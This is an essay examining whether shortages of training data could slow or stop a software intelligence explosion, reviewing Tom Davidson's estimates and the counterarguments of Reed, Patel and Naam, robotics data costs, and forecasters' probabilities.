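A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by improving its own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. Better AI would find better training methods, which would produce still better AI, and each step might take less time than the one before. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes such an explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new factories.

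Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates how much AI could speed up AI research, starting from the point when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that AI and people together might then do ten times as much thinking as people alone. Research also needs compute for experiments, so he assumes that the pace of software progress grows only as the square root of the amount of thinking, which would make it about three times as fast. AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast, because it also depends on chips.

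Davidson divides the future into three phases, and different kinds of data could run short in each:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Few records of skills such as choosing good experiments |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant problem | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | No human writing about techniques that AI has just invented |
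| Spread through the economy | A small problem if AI learns from as few examples as people do | A small problem if AI can learn from messy records | At first, no data on how people do most jobs |

He is most worried about the first phase. If training on one research task continues to do little to improve performance on others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. He thinks this might significantly delay the automation of AI research. He is more confident in his claims about what happens afterwards, which he defends against four objections.

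### Millions of examples for every job

Today's models need a huge number of examples to learn a job, and nobody has recorded enough examples of most of the thousands of jobs in the economy. Collecting those examples could take decades, so according to this objection, AI couldn't automate the economy quickly even after it had automated AI research.

Davidson thinks the first premise will stop being true, because AI researchers would invent a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. They would develop it on software tasks, but Davidson argues that it could still work elsewhere, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both games.

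He says that with an efficient algorithm, 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months and give AI about 300 years of experience in that job. The arithmetic is right, but no four-month recording can contain a complete five-year project. Together, the recordings could show people working at every stage of such projects without showing which early decisions turned out well.

Companies may also refuse to share their data. Davidson expects AI developers to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model for each company so that its competitors don't benefit. He also gives an example of how a deal could fail. Three sandwich companies earn $1 each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, or $3 each if they split it equally. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company captures $4 of that. It therefore earns more by holding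 out, while the two that sold are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. He still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### The end of data growth

The second objection is that AI has improved by training on exponentially more data, and that growth can't continue, let alone speed up. Davidson replies that a software explosion means getting the same skill from less compute and data, so it doesn't need growing training sets. Researchers can also run many experiments on the same text.

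Training on more text takes more compute, so a developer with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep enlarging its training sets for long, even if text were unlimited.

It is harder to say what produced the software progress that Davidson extrapolates. Better data may explain much of it. So may a few changes that help more in larger training runs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If better data explain most of it, the second objection becomes the third, which is about quality. Davidson says dependence on larger runs could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but he counts this as a shortage of compute.

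### Data better than any person can produce

Developers now improve their data by selecting the best human text, paying experts and building tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the best experts, developers will have no better human work to collect. Progress might then stop if it depends on better data.

Davidson accepts most of this but denies that progress would stop. It's often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so reinforcement learning can already produce solutions that no person could write. AI could also think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Both methods take more work than copying an expert, so he expects progress to slow at this point.

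The recent AI proofs of old conjectures support him, at least where a computer can check the answer. Checking research judgement may require a long experiment, and a developer would have to run many such experiments to learn which of two AI systems chooses better projects.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

Current models have learned a great deal about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. An AI that matched people at today's research might therefore fall behind them at research on its own inventions, an effect Davidson calls the paradigm tax.

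AI could describe each invention in a paper and add the paper to the next training set, but a model that learns inefficiently would need far more than one paper to learn about the invention. Davidson thinks AI could generate many varied examples, or find ways to learn from fewer. Either would take effort that today's research doesn't require. He adds that people also have to learn new techniques, and that thousands of copies of an AI could practise one at the same time.

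A reader commenting on Davidson's article makes a stronger version of the objection. The reader argues that good researchers must be able to learn from few examples to keep their judgement current as their field changes, so a meaningful explosion might be impossible until AI is roughly as sample-efficient as people. In his reply to the first objection, Davidson expects the explosion to produce that efficiency, but if the reader is right, the explosion couldn't start without it.

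### Would AI still accelerate?

Davidson argues that the last two problems make every step harder by about the same amount. In his example, AI would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the extra difficulty, these stages would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both stages would take 50% longer, but the second would still be a quarter as long as the first.

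This works if the shortage multiplies every step by the same number, but it might have other effects. The table uses invented figures for five steps, each of which would take half as long as the last if data were no problem:

| Effect of the shortage | Length of the five steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 23.3 |
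| Every step needs two extra months to collect data | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 | 25.5 |
| The difficulty doubles with each step | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 |

In the third case, AI keeps speeding up but can never complete a step in less than two months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each step falls rapidly towards zero. A fixed wait for data would therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion, though progress could still be very fast. In the fourth case, AI doesn't accelerate at all.

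The loss of human experts is most like the second case, because once AI has surpassed them, they are equally unavailable at every later step. But replacement data may still become harder for AI to produce with each step, since better work may take longer to check. The paradigm tax probably also grows at first, because human writing about AI would become outdated gradually.

Davidson also considers a more favourable possibility. If improving data gets steadily harder as it approaches the quality of the best human work, this difficulty has already slowed past progress, and AI might escape it after passing that level. Overall, he would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. That seems reasonable for research done entirely on computers, but his argument doesn't rule out that improving data will keep getting harder.

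### Reed's case for learning in the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that learning efficiently doesn't help an AI that has nothing to learn from. Reed thinks AI gets good at whatever it can practise, and that developers have no record of most tasks people do. Programming is an exception because the code people left online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it, and training on those is like trying to train AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

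Ho asks how well AI would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach the current level. Even 20 billion hours at $20 an hour would cost $400 billion, four times what he expects AI companies to spend on data in the coming years.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an AI that had never managed a real company couldn't tell whether its simulated company was realistic. Even in programming, he says, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems. He also argues, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no simulator could include what customers will prefer, because that isn't written down anywhere before they choose.

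He concludes that AI would become superhuman at most work only after companies had used it throughout the economy. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improved itself in isolation might get better at its tests without getting better at the work.

Reed told Transformer that the need for data would slow the automation of AI research too. He thinks that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would still need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years.

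His argument is strongest for work that depends on what other people want. It's weaker for AI research, where the developer owns the code, runs the experiments and sees the results. The TSMC example is about making chips, and a software explosion by definition doesn't need new ones. People also learn unfamiliar jobs by trying, without a record of how to do them. An AI that learned as efficiently could do the same, although it would still have to wait for real customers and results.

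Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems. Davidson suggests developing it on mathematics and code, then testing it on very different software, such as World of Warcraft, accounting programs and old government systems. Success there would be good evidence that the learner could pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly, though it would still have to wait for the results of a job that take five years to arrive.

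### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models need enormous numbers of expert examples for every skill. He accepted that developers could train models on common office tasks, but was more doubtful about jobs that regularly present unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. Until that autumn, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

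By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives three main reasons:

- AI has improved extremely quickly in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2026, one took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.
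- AI research rewards the same abilities. A company can benefit from trying thousands of combinations of known ideas, even if nobody develops a new theory to explain why one works.
- AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He hasn't concluded that models now learn efficiently, but he now thinks AI can automate research without first becoming good at learning jobs like video editing. He thinks that research would then produce systems that can learn such jobs well.

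In the same discussion, Patel answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who says that most of the difficulty is in defining good measures of progress and building the data behind them. He says researchers already have useful measures, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also says public training sets have improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in medicine or law, so AI could presumably do it too.

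This only partly answers Patel's earlier doubts. The evidence comes from his experiment with Han, which covered pretraining data up to 2025. Patel and Han point out that most of those training sets were selected from the same web archive, so better selection can help only up to a point. They didn't study training environments or examples written by experts, although Patel's June essay had named reinforcement learning as the main way developers were getting better data.

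### Naam's doubts

Naam also expects AI to become superhuman in formal mathematics and parts of programming, where computers can generate and check unlimited training data without waiting for people or the physical world. He doesn't think this will spread easily to other fields, because computers can't do the same there, and models still need far more data than people do and struggle to learn from continuing experience. He notes that Anthropic's figures, which Patel finds impressive, include no cases of AI completing research tasks entirely on its own.

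Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from data. If he is right, there is no runaway acceleration for a data shortage to stop. But if the loop is slightly stronger than it needs to be, even a small shortage could stop the acceleration. For example, if each step took 90% as long as the last, an 11% increase in difficulty per step would cancel the acceleration.

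### Robots have to start almost from nothing

Robotics shows what AI development is like without an internet full of examples. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* describes a common way to make training data, in which a person operates a robot by remote control to do a task such as pouring a glass of water. Software records the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and a model learns to predict the next movement. This resembles how a language model learns to predict the next token, except that somebody has to produce every example.

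Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) reports that Google used 13 robots for 17 months to record 130,000 examples for its 2022 model RT-1. The largest open collection has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Companies have more; Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours in less than a year.

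That is slightly more than the 92,000 hours a person spends awake before turning 18. Yet in May 2026, Tech Times reported that humanoid robots still couldn't fold a shirt reliably. The comparison is rough, because children feel what they touch and learn from their own mistakes. But it suggests that both inefficient learning and a lack of data hold back robots, as they do language models.

The cost of an hour of remote-controlled robot demonstrations fell from about $340 in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026. Nobody knows whether robots need as much training data as Llama 3, which used 15 trillion tokens. Matching that would take about 140 million hours of demonstrations if a second of video is worth 30 tokens, as Villalobos and colleagues assume. At $118 an hour, that would cost over $16 billion, compared with the roughly $6 billion investors put into humanoid robots in 2025.

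Companies are also filming people. DoorDash pays its couriers to record themselves doing housework, and a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the cleaners. But according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), one expert estimates that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is $85 to $115, only slightly less than a remote-controlled demonstration. EgoScale, a project that reported gains from human video, still needed matched demonstrations by people and robots, according to the same article.

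More hours of robot training data don't necessarily cover a wider range of settings. Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reports that many models that turn images and instructions into robot movements have trained in too few kinds of setting.

Robots can learn some skills in simulation. In 2025, the robotics company Figure described training a virtual copy of its robot to walk in a physics simulator. Simulators model damp surfaces, soft fabric and half-full cups less accurately, so skills that depend on touch often don't transfer to real robots.

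AI may make simulations much cheaper to build. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research in which coding agents create virtual environments and write the scoring rules for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box, without human demonstrations. O'Shei warns that a robot may learn the simulator's assumptions instead of how real motors and sensors behave, so developers still have to test on hardware.

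Robots could collect their own data while doing useful work, but they need data before they can do that work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

As Davidson points out in his first reply, the Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for controlling robots. But a design that transfers to a new field still needs data from that field, and robotics currently lacks enough. His forecast therefore depends on AI inventing an algorithm that both transfers and learns from as few examples as a person does.

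### What odds have people given?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at about 10%. More recently, he told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. That suggests he is no more worried than before, but he was talking about scaling in general and gave no new percentage. He also runs a company that benefits when investors expect progress to continue.

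His 10% isn't directly comparable with the Epoch AI team's 20% from 2022, which was about slower growth in training compute, not a stall in progress. Davidson gives no percentage.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's remaining 80% covers every reason this might not happen by then, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a data shortage.
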